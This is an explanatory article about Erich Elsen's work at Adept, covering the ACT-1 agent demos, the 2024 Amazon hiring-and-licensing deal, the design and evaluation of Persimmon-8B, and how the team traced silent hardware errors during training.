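# Erich Elsen at Adept: Persimmon-8B, Fuyu-8B and the Training of Models for Computer-Using Agents

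## Elsen, Adept and the 2024 deal with Amazon

Erich Elsen is a machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of Adept, a San Francisco startup that set out in 2022 to build AI that operates a computer for its user. He previously worked on high-performance computing (running very large calculations quickly across many processors) at the Chinese internet company Baidu, then did research at Google Brain and DeepMind. At Adept, he and his colleagues trained two small models, Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B, which the company released for public download in 2023. They also published an account of how they found faulty hardware in their training runs. In June 2024, Amazon hired Elsen and four other Adept founders and licensed the company's technology. Elsen stayed at Amazon for four months. In February 2026, GeekWire reported that he was a principal research scientist at the data and AI company Databricks.

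Elsen signed Adept's technical posts together with colleagues, so it is usually impossible to tell which of the ideas in them were his.

### Why Adept trained its own models

Adept launched on 26 April 2022 with $65 million from a funding round led by the investment firms Greylock and Addition. In its press release, Adept highlighted three founders. David Luan, the chief executive, had run Google's large-model programme and, before that, engineering at OpenAI. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar were two of the inventors of the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. The founding team was larger. Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022) counted seven Google Brain alumni in it, and according to The Decoder the group had been working together since about December 2021. Vaswani and Parmar later left to start another company, Essential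 AI.

The founders complained that models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, could write an email but could not open the mail program and send it. "We believe true general intelligence requires Transformers that can act," Luan said in the release. Adept proposed to train a model to use the software that office workers already use, such as Airtable, Photoshop and Tableau, and carry out requests made in ordinary language. One example in the launch post, which Clark (2022) excerpted in his newsletter, *Import AI 293*, was a request to draw stairs between two points in a blueprint. Clark regarded the company as one of several bets on how to make large general models useful.

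This plan largely explains why Adept wanted its own models. Its founders thought that existing models couldn't act, and they expected to fix this by training models on "every software tool and API" (an API lets one program give commands to another). They also expected the product and the research to be the same project, because a system that could use any program would be a good office assistant and, in their view, a practical route to general intelligence.

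In March 2023 Adept raised another $350 million to turn its research into products, train and fine-tune models, and hire staff (Adept, 2023). General Catalyst and Spark Capital led the round, and Microsoft and NVIDIA took part. The round valued Adept at $1 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon's AI Hiring of Adept Executives Is Under US FTC Scrutiny* (2024), which cited an earlier Forbes report.

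### How a language model works

Adept's models were transformers, and a handful of terms are enough to follow what Elsen and his colleagues did with them.

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. In a decoder-only transformer, a token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, several hundred times for a page of output.

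The numbers that govern the layers are called parameters, or weights, and "8B" in a model's name means it has about eight billion of them. They start out close to random. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. As this is repeated over an enormous amount of text, the parameters come to encode grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning.

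A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Long contexts require a lot of time and memory because attention compares tokens in pairs. With *n* tokens there are roughly *n*²/2 pairs, so a thousand tokens give about half a million comparisons and two thousand give about two million. Tri Dao wrote in a January 2023 post for Adept that doubling the length of the text quadruples the time and memory that attention needs. This is a pressing problem for agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking actions, because an agent has to keep track of both the current screen and the steps it has already taken.

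The main training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as answering questions or clicking the right button. A developer that lets anyone download the finished parameters has released open weights. The licence sets what people may do with them, and the developer can still keep the training data private.

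### ACT-1

Adept showed its first large model, the Action Transformer, in videos released on 14 September 2022. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), the post accompanying the videos, gave the company's guiding definition of general intelligence in an AI as the ability to do anything a person can do at a computer.

ACT-1 worked through a Chrome browser extension. The extension gave the model a custom "rendering" of the visible part of a web page, and the model chose an action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling, on one of the page's elements. The extension performed the action, and the cycle repeated with the changed page. In one video, a user asks for a house in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000. ACT-1 searches the property site Redfin and changes the filters until a suitable house appears. In another, it completes a task that would ordinarily take ten or more clicks in Salesforce,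 a program for managing customer records. Adept also showed the model working in spreadsheets, combining several tools, looking up facts it lacked, and correcting a mistake after a single piece of human feedback.

Adept selected these demonstrations and did not report a success rate for any task or how many attempts each video took, so the videos show only that ACT-1 could do these things at least once. Adept disclosed that it had sped the videos up, and it acknowledged that the model was slow and could not do everything. The browser extension also limited ACT-1, since much of what people do at a computer happens outside a browser. A year later, with Fuyu-8B, Elsen and his co-authors returned to the question of how a model should take in a screen.

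In a short passage on safety in the post, Adept wrote that such systems could do harm if misused or if "misaligned with user preferences". It planned to judge its models by how well they satisfied users, and to address misuse through machine-learning techniques and a gradual rollout. This plan is thin for a system meant to do "arbitrary things on a computer", and it treats user satisfaction as the main test, though a satisfied user may not have noticed a mistake.

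Adept's main publications over the following two years, with their signatories, were these:

- January 2023: FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention (Tri Dao)
- March 2023: the $350 million funding round (Adept Team)
- September 2023: Persimmon-8B, a language model with open weights (Elsen and co-authors)
- October 2023: Fuyu-8B, a model with open weights that also takes in images (Elsen and co-authors)
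- January 2024: Fuyu-Heavy, a larger successor to Fuyu-8B (Adept Team)
- June 2024: the agreement with Amazon (Adept, as a company)

The account of the hardware faults, another joint post, belongs to the same body of work.

### The deal of 28 June 2024

By mid-2024 Adept was looking for a larger partner. On 18 June Garfinkle and Goldman (2024) cited three people who knew of talks between Adept and Microsoft, in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*. Microsoft, already an investor in Adept, replied that it had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". Ten days later Adept announced that its leaders were going to Amazon.

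Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation, told his staff about the deal in a memo that GeekWire published. Amazon was hiring Luan and four co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Kelsey Szot and Elsen. It was also licensing Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) and "a few datasets". The licence was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using the technology and selling it to others. Luan would lead a new team called AGI Autonomy and report to Prasad. Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became chief executive of the remaining company.

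Most of Adept's employees left, though sources differ on how many stayed. Adept had around 100 employees according to LinkedIn, and Amazon said that about 20 would stay. Five weeks later, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that Adept had kept about a third.

Adept wrote that continuing with both general intelligence and an agent product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", the large general models on which developers build many products. The smaller Adept would work only on agents, with the models it already had. MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team* quoted the company's reference to "happy beta customers". Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) gave a harsher summary, that Adept had released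 some open-source models and failed to launch a successful commercial product. This is compatible with Adept's explanation, because a company with test customers and little revenue has to pay for each new model with investors' money. Adept had already raised over $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024).

In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, Luan also blamed Google's organisation for its loss of the lead in language models to OpenAI. He said Google should have given the researcher Noam Shazeer half of its TPUs, the company's own AI chips, and "then I think they would have destroyed us". If Luan believed that concentrated computing power decides such contests, he had a reason to prefer Amazon to a startup of a hundred people.

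The companies did not publish the price. Albergotti, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that Adept would receive around $25 million and that investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in. The founders arranged to repay the investors from funds that Amazon had paid, and Luan oversaw the process. Roughly breaking even was a poor result for venture investors, who rely on a few large gains to cover many losses.

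### Whether it was an acquisition in disguise

In the United States, antitrust authorities review large mergers before they close. The deal did not trigger that review because Amazon bought no stake in Adept, and Adept's ownership did not change. Amazon still hired most of the startup's staff and gained the right to use its technology.

Microsoft had made a very similar deal three months earlier, when it hired most of the employees of the chatbot startup Inflection AI and agreed to pay about $650 million in licensing fees. The Information remarked that Microsoft seemed to be teaching Amazon how to make a deal that resembled an acquisition without formally being one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, was already investigating the Inflection deal. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the agency had also asked Amazon for details about Adept. The inquiry was informal, and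 the people who described it to Bloomberg said that it might never become a full investigation.

Albergotti made the best case for taking the deal at face value. He argued that Adept had people, a sales business and AI models, and Amazon wanted only the people. Amazon could have hired them with large bonuses and left the investors with nothing, but the payment spared the founders from doing that to backers they might need again. In his view, forbidding such deals would either discourage employees from working where they like or make investors warier of funding startups.

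The claim that Amazon wanted only the people is weak, because Prasad told his own staff that the licensed technology "will accelerate our roadmap for building digital agents". Still, Albergotti was right that AI models age quickly, and Amazon's licence did not stop Adept from offering the same models to a competitor. Adept could keep its models after licensing them, so the loss of the researchers who knew how to train the next ones mattered more.

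In a 2023 statement that Albergotti quoted, the FTC said that engineering talent is scarce and that powerful companies may try to lock it in. The agency wanted talented people to be free to move, without contracts that bar them from working for competitors, and the Adept founders did move freely. It is therefore unclear whether the FTC's concern about talent counts against a deal in which the people Amazon hired left by choice and Amazon compensated those left behind.

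No enforcement action is known to have followed. When GeekWire revisited the deal in February 2026, it said only that the FTC had reportedly examined it in 2024.

### What became of the team

Amazon formally set up its AGI Lab in San Francisco in December 2024, with Luan in charge. GeekWire later wrote that the lab had started with several dozen former Adept employees, more than the "few other" colleagues Prasad had mentioned in his memo. The lab's first major release was Nova Act, a model and developer toolkit for agents that, like Adept's ACT-1, work in a web browser. Amazon unveiled it in March 2025 and made it generally available that December. Luan listed Hertz, the password manager 1Password and Amazon itself among its users.

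Judging by his dates, Elsen had little to do with the lab. His four months at Amazon began in the summer of 2024, so they would have ended in the autumn, before the lab formally existed. Odena and Nye stayed about a year and then went to Meta as research scientists. Luan announced his departure in February 2026, less than two years after he arrived, writing that with AGI "so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new abilities. Of the five founders Amazon had hired, only Szot was still there.

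In his farewell post, Luan claimed that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". The known moves support a narrower claim. Former Adept founders had gone to Meta and Databricks, and Bryan Silverthorn, another Adept hire, was still leading research on training agent models at Amazon. This is a respectable spread for a company of about a hundred people, but it does not cover every major lab, and the moves alone do not show that Adept's technology went with its people.

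Amazon then closed the lab. On 22 July 2026, Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, quoted a company spokesperson confirming that Amazon was "eliminating some roles" in its AGI organisation. Amazon also confirmed to GeekWire that it was closing the San Francisco site, where the team had peaked at about 80 people. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described the lab as barely 18 months old and interpreted the closure as a retreat from a race that Amazon had never led.

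A week later Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported that the company was phasing out most of the Nova line, including the Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas models. Amazon would keep supporting existing customers but put the development money into a single new frontier model under Pieter Abbeel. Abbeel had come to Amazon in 2024 from the robotics startup Covariant, through another deal in which Amazon hired the team and licensed the technology. Constantin called the Covariant deal an acquisition.

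## Training and serving a small language model: Persimmon-8B

Persimmon-8B is a decoder-only transformer that Adept trained from scratch on text and code and released on 7 September 2023. It came out of the company's early work on larger models for its agent. In *Releasing Persimmon-8B*, Elsen, Odena and colleagues (2023) called it the most capable model under ten billion parameters with a fully permissive licence. They compared it mainly with Llama 2 7B, whose weights Meta had released that summer.

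### A context of 16,384 tokens

Elsen and colleagues trained Persimmon-8B on sequences of 16,384 tokens throughout, whereas other open models of the time did most of their training on sequences of 4,096 or fewer. Dao pointed out in *FlashAttention* (2023) that an agent's work can need far more than the roughly 2,000 tokens then standard.

Long sequences require extra arithmetic to compare tokens with one another. If *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token), these comparisons take roughly *n*/(12*d*) as much arithmetic as multiplying by a layer's weights. Persimmon's width is 4,096, so they add about 4% at 2,048 tokens and a third at 16,384. Moving the intermediate results in and out of memory was a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

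In the attention step, the model computes three lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax function), and uses the weights to average the values:

$$S = QK^{\top}, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

A standard program writes the full tables *S* and *P* to the GPU's main memory and then reads them back. At 16,384 tokens, each table has 268 million entries. Persimmon needs one *S* and one *P* for each of its 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in each of its 36 layers.

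FlashAttention computes attention one block at a time, without writing the tables out. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip and computes that block's contribution to the output. Each softmax weight depends on the total for its whole row, so the program keeps a running maximum and a running total, and rescales the partial output whenever a new block changes them. The result is exact, and memory use grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square.

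Tri Dao, who also signed the Persimmon post, adapted the method to long sequences while he was a part-time research fellow at Adept. The first version gave each head of each sequence to one worker, a group of threads on the GPU. NVIDIA's A100 chip has 108 processors, and training on long sequences across many GPUs might leave each GPU with one sequence and about ten heads, so most of its processors would sit idle. Dao also divided the work along the length of each sequence. At 8,000 tokens this made attention 2.2 to 2.7 times as fast as the usual implementations, and training at that length used the hardware only 7% less efficiently than training at 2,000. The longer context also lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 5.45 to 5.24. In July 2023, Dao's *FlashAttention-2* roughly doubled the speed again.

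### Changes to the standard design

After attention, each layer runs a feed-forward block. One matrix expands a token's list of numbers to four times its width, an activation function changes each number separately, and a second matrix shrinks the list back. Persimmon's activation function is the squared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the positive ones. *Primer* (2021), a search for more efficient transformers, had found this the most effective of its modifications. Elsen and colleagues were also interested in the zeros, which often made up more than 90% of the output, because a program could skip reading the weights they would multiply. The second matrix holds a third of a layer's weights, so skipping them could avoid at most about 30% of the layer's weight reads when the model generates one token at a time. Adept described this as an opportunity and reported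 no speed-up from it. NVIDIA's later Nemotron-3 design also uses the squared ReLU, according to *Training nGPT* (2026).

Attention by itself ignores word order. Persimmon represents it with rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model multiplies a query with a key, only the difference between the two angles affects the score, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed, and a constant called the base sets the range of speeds. Elsen and colleagues changed the base so that the model could still distinguish positions across 16,384 tokens. Based on unpublished internal experiments, they preferred rotary encoding to Alibi, a method that lowers the score between two tokens as the distance between them grows.

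They also normalised the queries and keys, rescaling each list to a standard size before the multiplication. Without this step, scores can grow until the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a single token, and training may then break down. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) described this failure in image models of around eight billion parameters, after a few thousand steps. Persimmon is about that size, and its run of 375,000 steps would have been expensive to lose. Each Persimmon head works with lists of 64 numbers, so normalisation keeps every score between −8 and 8, apart from a learned scaling factor. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) later called the technique a simple and effective remedy that also allows higher learning rates.

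Persimmon has separate tables for its input embeddings and for scoring the possible next tokens, whereas many models use a single table for both. Adept trained the model in a pipeline, with different layers on different GPUs, so the two uses were at opposite ends of the pipeline. With a shared table, the two ends would have had to combine their gradients for about a billion parameters at every step, possibly over slow connections. Elsen and colleagues said that using two tables was purely an engineering convenience and added nothing to the model's capacity.

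Each table is large because the vocabulary has 262,000 tokens. A bigger vocabulary has more long tokens, so a given text takes fewer tokens. Adept reserved 70,000 unused entries for other kinds of input, such as images. Anyone short of memory could delete these entries from both tables and remove about 570 million parameters.

### Parameters, tokens and the Chinchilla ratio

Elsen and colleagues gave Persimmon-8B's size as approximately 9.3 billion parameters, but the "8B" in its name fits a count that includes only one of its two embedding tables. A standard layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights, or 201 million at Persimmon's width of 4,096, so its 36 layers have 7.25 billion. One embedding table adds 1.07 billion, for a total of 8.3 billion, and the second brings it to 9.4 billion. The files on Adept's *persimmon-8b-chat* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, total 18.8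 gigabytes, which is also 9.4 billion parameters at two bytes each. The smaller count better reflects the computation needed to run the model, because the program looks up only one row of the input table for each token.

Training took 375,000 steps. Each step used 120 sequences of 16,384 tokens, for a total of 737 billion tokens, about three-quarters text and one-quarter code. That is around 89 tokens for each of the 8.3 billion parameters.

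Elsen had helped to establish a much lower figure. He was one of the 22 authors of the Chinchilla paper, named after the model it introduced. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and, in one of three analyses, fitted the prediction error to a formula:

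$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an ideal model, and the other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too little text. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, one of these two terms can shrink only if the other grows. All three analyses found that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. For a ten-billion-parameter model, the best amount was 205 billion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained with the same amount of compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

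Persimmon received more than four times the recommended amount of training data. This doesn't contradict the paper, because Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the computation used in training, and a company that runs its model all day also uses computation for every token the model processes afterwards. Running a model takes about 2*N* operations per token, a third of what training takes. Running Persimmon would therefore have taken as much computation as training it after 2.2 trillion tokens of use. An agent that read a fresh, full context before every action would process that many tokens in about 135 million actions.

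Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the computation used in training to that used in serving and looked for the way to reach a given quality with the lowest total. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process two trillion tokens in use. Training a seven-billion-parameter model for longer instead saves 17% of the total computation. To test whether small models keep improving with more training, they trained 47 of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving, though more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained far above the Chinchilla ratio as deliberately overtrained to make them cheap to run.

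Adept also had a simpler reason to stop at eight billion parameters. Elsen and colleagues called this size a sweet spot for people without large computing resources, who could fine-tune such a model on a single GPU and run it on a recent MacBook, or perhaps a phone. When hardware limits a model's size, training it on more text is one of the few ways left to improve it.

### Fast inference in Python

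Inference, which means running a trained model, has two sources of delay. Python, the language most researchers write their models in, takes a little time to launch each operation on the GPU, and every new token requires a long series of operations. A program that performs these operations separately also writes each intermediate result to memory and immediately reads it back. Fusing several operations into one kernel, a single program that runs on the GPU, avoids this extra reading and writing.

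The usual remedy was to rewrite the model in C++, as NVIDIA had done in its FasterTransformer library. Every change to the model then had to be implemented twice, once for training and once for inference, which Adept's researchers found too slow and error-prone while they were still changing the design. They kept the Python code but called a fused attention kernel from FasterTransformer, which worked unmodified because their design changes didn't affect the core of the attention calculation. To reduce the launching delays, they used CUDA graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it as a unit. This suits text generation, which repeats the same sequence for every token.

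With a short prompt, the model produced about 56 tokens per second on one 80 GB A100. Elsen and colleagues said this was faster than FasterTransformer but did not report FasterTransformer's speed.

Memory speed limits how fast the model can generate tokens. To produce one token, the GPU has to read 8.3 billion weights, or 16.6 gigabytes. The A100's memory delivers up to 2.0 terabytes per second, according to Dao's *FlashAttention-2*, so reading the weights takes at least 8.3 milliseconds, which limits generation to about 120 tokens per second. Adept reached a little under half of that. This is good for code that researchers can still edit easily, but reading the weights explains less than half of the time per token.

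The limit applies only to short prompts because the GPU also has to read the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. At Persimmon's full context, these take up about 9.7 gigabytes if stored at two bytes per number. That would lower the limit to about 76 tokens per second for the long inputs Adept had designed the model to handle.

### Testing by generated answers

Elsen and colleagues objected to the common way of testing language models, in which the model never writes an answer. They gave as an example a question from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the model must choose what happens next. In one option she gets into a bathtub with the dog, and in another she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

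The common way to score a model on a multiple-choice question is to compute the probability it assigns to each option, multiplying the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, and so on. The option with the highest product counts as the model's choice. Longer options tend to score lower because they have more factors below one, so some testers correct for length. Adept instead gave the model the question and checked whether it wrote (a), (b), (c) or (d). Elsen and colleagues accepted that probabilities are a fine measure of a model's knowledge, but they tested its written answers because those are what users read.

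The scoring method can change the results considerably. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three ways of scoring the same models on MMLU. The largest LLaMA model, from the generation before Llama 2, scored 63.7% when it had to generate the letter of its answer and 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of the full answers. Falcon-7B lost to the smallest LLaMA when the models generated a letter but beat it when the program compared full answers. However, comparing the probabilities of the four letters gave the largest LLaMA 63.6%, almost the same as generation. Adept's contrast between generating and scoring is therefore too simple, at least for MMLU, where it mattered more whether the program scored a letter or a full answer.

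Adept published its prompts and these results, in per cent. Each model received one worked example before each question. "FT" is a version of Persimmon that Adept fine-tuned to follow instructions, and MPT is an open model from MosaicML.

| Test | MPT 7B Instruct | Llama 2 7B base | Persimmon base | Persimmon FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.2 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 49.1 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
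| ARC Easy (school science) | 32.5 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 64.0 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 28.8 | 43.8 | 34.5 | 46.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 33.9 | 36.6 | 24.3 | 17.2 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 12.8 | 0 / 12.2 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

The table doesn't really support Elsen and colleagues' conclusion that their base model matched Llama 2 with only 37% as much training data. The two base models score about the same on MMLU and Winogrande, but Winogrande questions have two choices, so scores around 51 are close to chance. Persimmon leads on code and trails on the other three tests by 5.6, 9.3 and 12.3 points. Its average over the six tests is 35.6, compared with 39.0 for Llama 2.

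The code result also shows a weakness in Adept's evaluation method. Llama 2 produced no valid code when Adept tested it, and its score of 12.2 comes from Meta's paper. If Adept's prompts could reduce a working model's score to zero on one test, they may have lowered its scores on others. Persimmon's lead over Llama 2 is about eleven of HumanEval's 164 problems.

The fine-tuned model did better, scoring highest on everything except TriviaQA, where fine-tuning lowered its score. But Adept compared it with a Llama 2 that had not been fine-tuned, and practice at following instructions helps on a test that requires answers in a fixed format. Persimmon was trained on 37% as much data as Llama 2 7B, but it is a larger model and its long context adds arithmetic, so its training took roughly half as much computation. Coming fairly close to Meta's model with that much computation was still a good result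 for a startup.

### The release and the dispute over safety

Elsen and colleagues wrote that Adept was "not in the business of shipping isolated language models". The company planned to sell an agent, so it gave up little by releasing a small text model for free. They said they were amazed by how capable small models were becoming and wanted others to have a better one to build on. The Apache licence allows commercial use and modification with few conditions, whereas Meta had attached its own terms to Llama 2.

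The licence for the chat version is less certain. The European Open Source AI Index's *Persimmon* entry lists it as Apache too, but SourcePulse's *adept-inference* page, a summary of Adept's code repository, gives a licence that forbids commercial use. According to SourcePulse, the code as supplied needed an 80-gigabyte GPU, although users could shrink the model to fit smaller hardware. Adept described the release as open source, but "open weights" is more accurate because the index links to the weights and not to any training data.

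Adept stated in the announcement that it had added no fine-tuning or filtering to control toxic output, because this was "a raw model release". Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 340* that Adept's approach to safety and ethics was "to skip it entirely and clearly announce this". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competing model developer that presents itself as focused on safety. He also expected small models like this one to "proliferate wildly", since they fit on a single GPU or less.

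Adept was at least candid about the lack of safety training, which base models normally don't have. Such training would also have given limited protection, because anyone able to fine-tune the model on one GPU could have removed its effects. But "raw" is an odd word for a release that included a chat version, which Adept had already fine-tuned to be useful. Adept could have worked on that version's safety at the same time, or at least measured the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues, including Elsen, had scored 25,000 samples of Chinchilla's output for toxicity and tested the model for gender bias. The Persimmon announcement has no comparable figures.

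### Small open models since 2023

Persimmon's lead was short, because twenty days after its release the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, also under an Apache licence, and reported that it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in all the company's tests. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, whose eight-billion-parameter version scored 62.2% on HumanEval, according to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024). Meta had trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, about twenty times Persimmon's total and far beyond the Chinchilla ratio.

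In January 2026, *RedSage* reported that the base version of Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 78.7% on MMLU. Persimmon's base model had scored 36.5%. The testing methods differ, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

Many newer open models reduce the computation needed for inference in another way. They are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *No Second Run* (2026) compared seven such base models, most with 26 to 35 billion total parameters and three or four billion in use at a time. Qwen3.5 had the best average over 13 tests, and the best HumanEval score was 78.8%. Such a model reads fewer weights per token than Persimmon did, so memory speed allows it to generate more tokens per second. But all its parameters still have to fit in memory, and 30 billion of them take up 60 gigabytes at two bytes each.

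## Finding a machine that miscalculates during training

One chip that miscalculates can spoil a training run as long as Persimmon-8B's. A modern AI chip has nearly 100 billion transistors, each switching about a billion times a second, and most software is written as if none of them ever makes a mistake. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. In *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023) described how they traced such errors at Adept to a single machine. Elsen's background in high-performance computing suited him to the work.

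### Three steps and three curves

Adept's large runs used data-parallel training, in which every machine has a copy of the model and works on different text. Each training step has three parts:

1. Each machine computes its local gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction error on that machine's text.
2. The machines add their gradients together, and every machine receives the total. This operation is an all-reduce.
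3. Each machine uses the total to update its own parameters and its optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each change.

For machine *i* with text *x<sub>i</sub>*, parameters *θ* and optimiser state *s*, the three parts are:

$$g_i = f(x_i, \theta), \qquad G = \sum_i g_i, \qquad (\theta_{\text{new}}, s_{\text{new}}) = u(\theta, s, G)$$

The machines don't send one another their updated parameters. Their copies stay identical only because every machine starts from the same numbers and performs the same calculation.

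Engineers monitor a training run by plotting its loss, or prediction error. If the loss climbs slowly, the developers have usually chosen poor settings. If it suddenly becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero), the likely cause is hardware, because a well-built modern transformer almost never fails this way in one step. Elsen and his co-authors worried most about a curve that looks normal but is slightly wrong. Nobody would know to stop the run, and the errors could build up until training collapsed or the model stopped learning.

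### Tracing the fault to one machine

The investigation began with a sudden NaN. The team restarted training on the same machines from the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and the NaN came back at a different step. This was suspicious but didn't prove that a machine was faulty, because two healthy runs of the same program usually differ a little.

Two runs of the same calculation can give different results because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run.

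The team therefore made the run deterministic, forcing the program to do everything in the same order each time. The resulting slowdown can be negligible or large, depending on the hardware and software. Repeated runs now matched exactly until the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. Then one run produced a slightly different loss instead of a NaN. Healthy hardware could not have done this, so the team had proof of a hardware fault and reason to think that earlier runs might have gone wrong unnoticed.

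Elsen and colleagues concluded that the fault was in a part of the hardware that error-correcting codes did not protect, although memory errors were the most obvious explanation. Data-centre chips protect their memory with these codes, which are extra bits that usually let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. When the hardware detects two, it stops the program. Adept's program had kept running, and the error counters showed nothing unusual.

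To find the faulty machine, the team ran the same deterministic job separately on every machine and waited for one to produce a different result. One did within 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After the team replaced that machine, the training job ran for weeks without a NaN. In the team's later experience, faults usually appeared within 1,000 seconds, rarely took up to 10,000 (just under three hours), and almost never took longer. Programs that only multiply matrices, such as the stress test GPU Burn, sometimes missed these faults. A training job also uses the chip's other circuits, several kinds of memory and the connections between devices.

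### Errors that a checksum catches

For runs in progress, the team added a check that uses less compute. At regular intervals, each machine condenses its parameters and optimiser state into a checksum, a short number that changes if the data change, and the machines compare their checksums.

Comparing the machines' copies of the model catches an error in the update, because the faulty machine's copy ends up different from the others, but it misses an error in the local gradients. In that case the faulty machine adds its wrong gradient to the total, and every machine receives the same wrong total. The copies remain identical, so only repeating the calculation would reveal the problem.

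Adept also found an odd split in its checksums, with a third of the machines agreeing on one value and the other two-thirds on another. That many machines could not have made the same mistake independently, so the team looked at how the all-reduce passes numbers between machines.

In a common version, the machines form a ring and each divides its gradients into chunks. With three machines, A, B and C, each has three chunks. A sends to B, B to C, and C to A.

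| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| After pass 1 (adding) | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| After pass 2 (adding) | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
| After pass 3 (copying) | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After pass 4 (copying) | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

After two passes, each machine has one finished sum. C has the 111, which it copies to A in the third pass, and A copies it to B in the fourth. If the transfer from C to A turns 111 into 119, A stores 119 and passes it on, so A and B are both wrong. If the error happens between A and B, only B is wrong. The checksums split two to one in both cases, and a majority vote would choose the wrong value in the first case. Comparing checksums can't detect an error made during the adding passes, because the error becomes part of a sum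 that every machine then copies.

The check needs duplicate copies. Many developers save memory by dividing the parameters and optimiser state among their machines, a method known as full sharding. Each machine then updates only its own share, so there is no second copy to compare.

Elsen and his co-authors hoped that a machine making undetectable errors would eventually make a detectable one too. Engineers could then return to a checkpoint from well before the fault.

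### How common and how harmful silent errors are

Elsen and his co-authors wrote that the industry had previously discussed silent corruption only as a problem with CPUs, a computer's general-purpose processors. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) had described it that way at Facebook. Elsen and his co-authors overlooked academic research on AI chips, some of it from 2017, but first-hand accounts from large training runs were rare.

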